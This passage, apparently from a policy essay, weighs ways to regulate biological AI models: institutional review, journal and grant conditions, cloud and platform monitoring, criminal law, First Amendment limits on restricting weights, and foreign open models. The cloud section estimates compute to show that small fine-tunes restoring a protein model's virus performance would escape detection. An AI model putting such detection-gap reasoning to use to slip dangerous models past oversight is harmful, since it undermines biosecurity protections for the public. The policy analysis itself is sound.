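A university could ask its own committee to check the evaluation. The committee could compare the model with the original proposal and confirm that an outside evaluator had seen the results. But the committee might miss a model that nobody declared. Training RoseTTAFold took only eight chips for four weeks, which would be hard to notice on a large university's computers. Committee members may also know little about machine learning, or feel uncomfortable delaying a colleague's paper.

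Journals could refuse to publish a paper without a statement about testing. Such requirements can change how scientists behave. In 2005, leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register clinical trials publicly, and registrations rose sharply within months. But AI researchers often post a paper and the model's weights online before a journal reviews the paper, so the journal might refuse it only after the model has been released. Online repositories could ask for the same statement when researchers upload a paper or weights.

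A start-up, an institute that relies on private donors, or a professor who trains a model with personal money could avoid grant conditions. Journals have little power over developers who don't care about publishing in them. Private foundations could add conditions of their own, but a general duty would still require a law that applies regardless of funding.

### Individuals

A law requiring hobbyists to register their models would be hard to enforce because police cannot see what is on a home computer, whereas they can see whether a car on a public road has the required number plates. Most hobbyists who complied would be harmless, and someone planning an attack would stay off the register. American police generally need a warrant to search a home, and downloading a lawful public model would not by itself be grounds for one.

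Cloud companies, which rent out chips, can see more. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, but the governor vetoed it. This approach could help to find a large biological model. If a chip performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run the size of Evo 2's would occupy 2,000 chips for about six weeks:

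(2.2 × 10²⁴) ÷ (2,000 × 3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.7 million seconds, or 42 days

It would be nearly useless for finding small modifications. Maiwald and colleagues needed at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations to restore a protein model's performance on viruses:

(2.4 × 10¹⁹) ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴) = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

A job that uses one rented chip for a day looks like many ordinary jobs. The cloud company could tell them apart only by inspecting customers' data, which would threaten the privacy of hospitals and businesses that use the same service.

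A hosting platform has a better chance, because it can see what people publish. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass any law requiring platforms to question uploaders or remove dangerous models, because federal law protects platforms from many state-law claims over what their users post.

Criminal law can punish people who mean to cause harm. US federal law bans biological weapons. It also makes it a crime to distribute information about making a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a violent federal crime, or to give that information to a person known to plan such a use. Prosecutors might be able to use this law against somewho deliberately built a model for an attacker. They could not use it against a careless hobbyist who published a dangerous model without intending or knowing of any attack.

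### Free speech and model weights

A US law against publishing a model's weights before the model is tested could face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, the government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and it treated posting the software online as an export.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged these rules so that he could publish an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional because it gave officials wide discretion and applicants no prompt route to court. But the full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place, so the decision does not bind other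 courts.

Two later rulings still stand. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

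Model weights fit *Corley* better than *Junger*. A programmer writes source code for other people to read, but training sets weights automatically, and people mostly learn what the weights do by running the model. But scientists also study weights directly, and publish them partly to share their discoveries. It is uncertain how the Supreme Court would treat weights.

If a court followed *Corley*, the government would have to show that a testing rule served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Preventing a pandemic clearly qualifies, but the government would find it harder to show that the rule helped, since no test of biological models yet produces results with an established link to real harm.

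Courts are also especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a system for approving films because it lacked safeguards such as a short deadline and prompt review by a judge. Courts occasionally allow a delay when the danger is extreme. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

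A law that let officials hold back any biological model indefinitely would therefore probably fail in court. A narrow rule would have a better chance. It could cover only models trained on listed pathogen data, allow 30 days for testing, and let the developer publish after that unless the government persuaded a judge to block publication. Grant conditions are also easier to defend, because scientists can decline the money. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the government can't use such conditions to control what people say outside the funded project.

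### Developers abroad

Governments can enforce their rules against foreign companies that want access to their markets. The European Commission insists that its digital laws apply wherever a company is based, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). In July 2026, the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million under a different law. New York's RAISE Act covers frontier models deployed or operating in the state, even if the developer trained them elsewhere. But enforcement can cause diplomatic trouble. Most leading developers are based outside the EU, and Trump has accused the EU of using technology law to target American companies.

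A foreign university that gives away a model's weights may have no local office, sales or assets, so a fine would have little effect. Governments could ask platforms to remove the model, but copies would remain available elsewhere. The China FIREWALL Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the New York Republican Nick LaLota on 1 October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. These measures could protect government systems but would not prevent anyone else from downloading a foreign biological model.

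If an equally capable open model is available from abroad, delaying a domestic one would hinder research considerably and add little safety. The case for testing is much stronger when the domestic model is more capable than foreign ones, because a delay would give DNA suppliers and public health agencies time to prepare before foreign developers caught up.

Governments can also test foreign open models without the developers' permission, because anyone can download the weights. Governments could not prevent the release, but DNA suppliers could use the results to improve their screening, and large companies could use them to decide which tools to include when testing their agents.

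Countries would get more from these tests if they used the same methods. Christoph describes an international network working towards this, whose members include the EU, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but he does not list China. According to Saxena, Liccardo plans to introduce a bill that would let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on safety measures and testing protocols.
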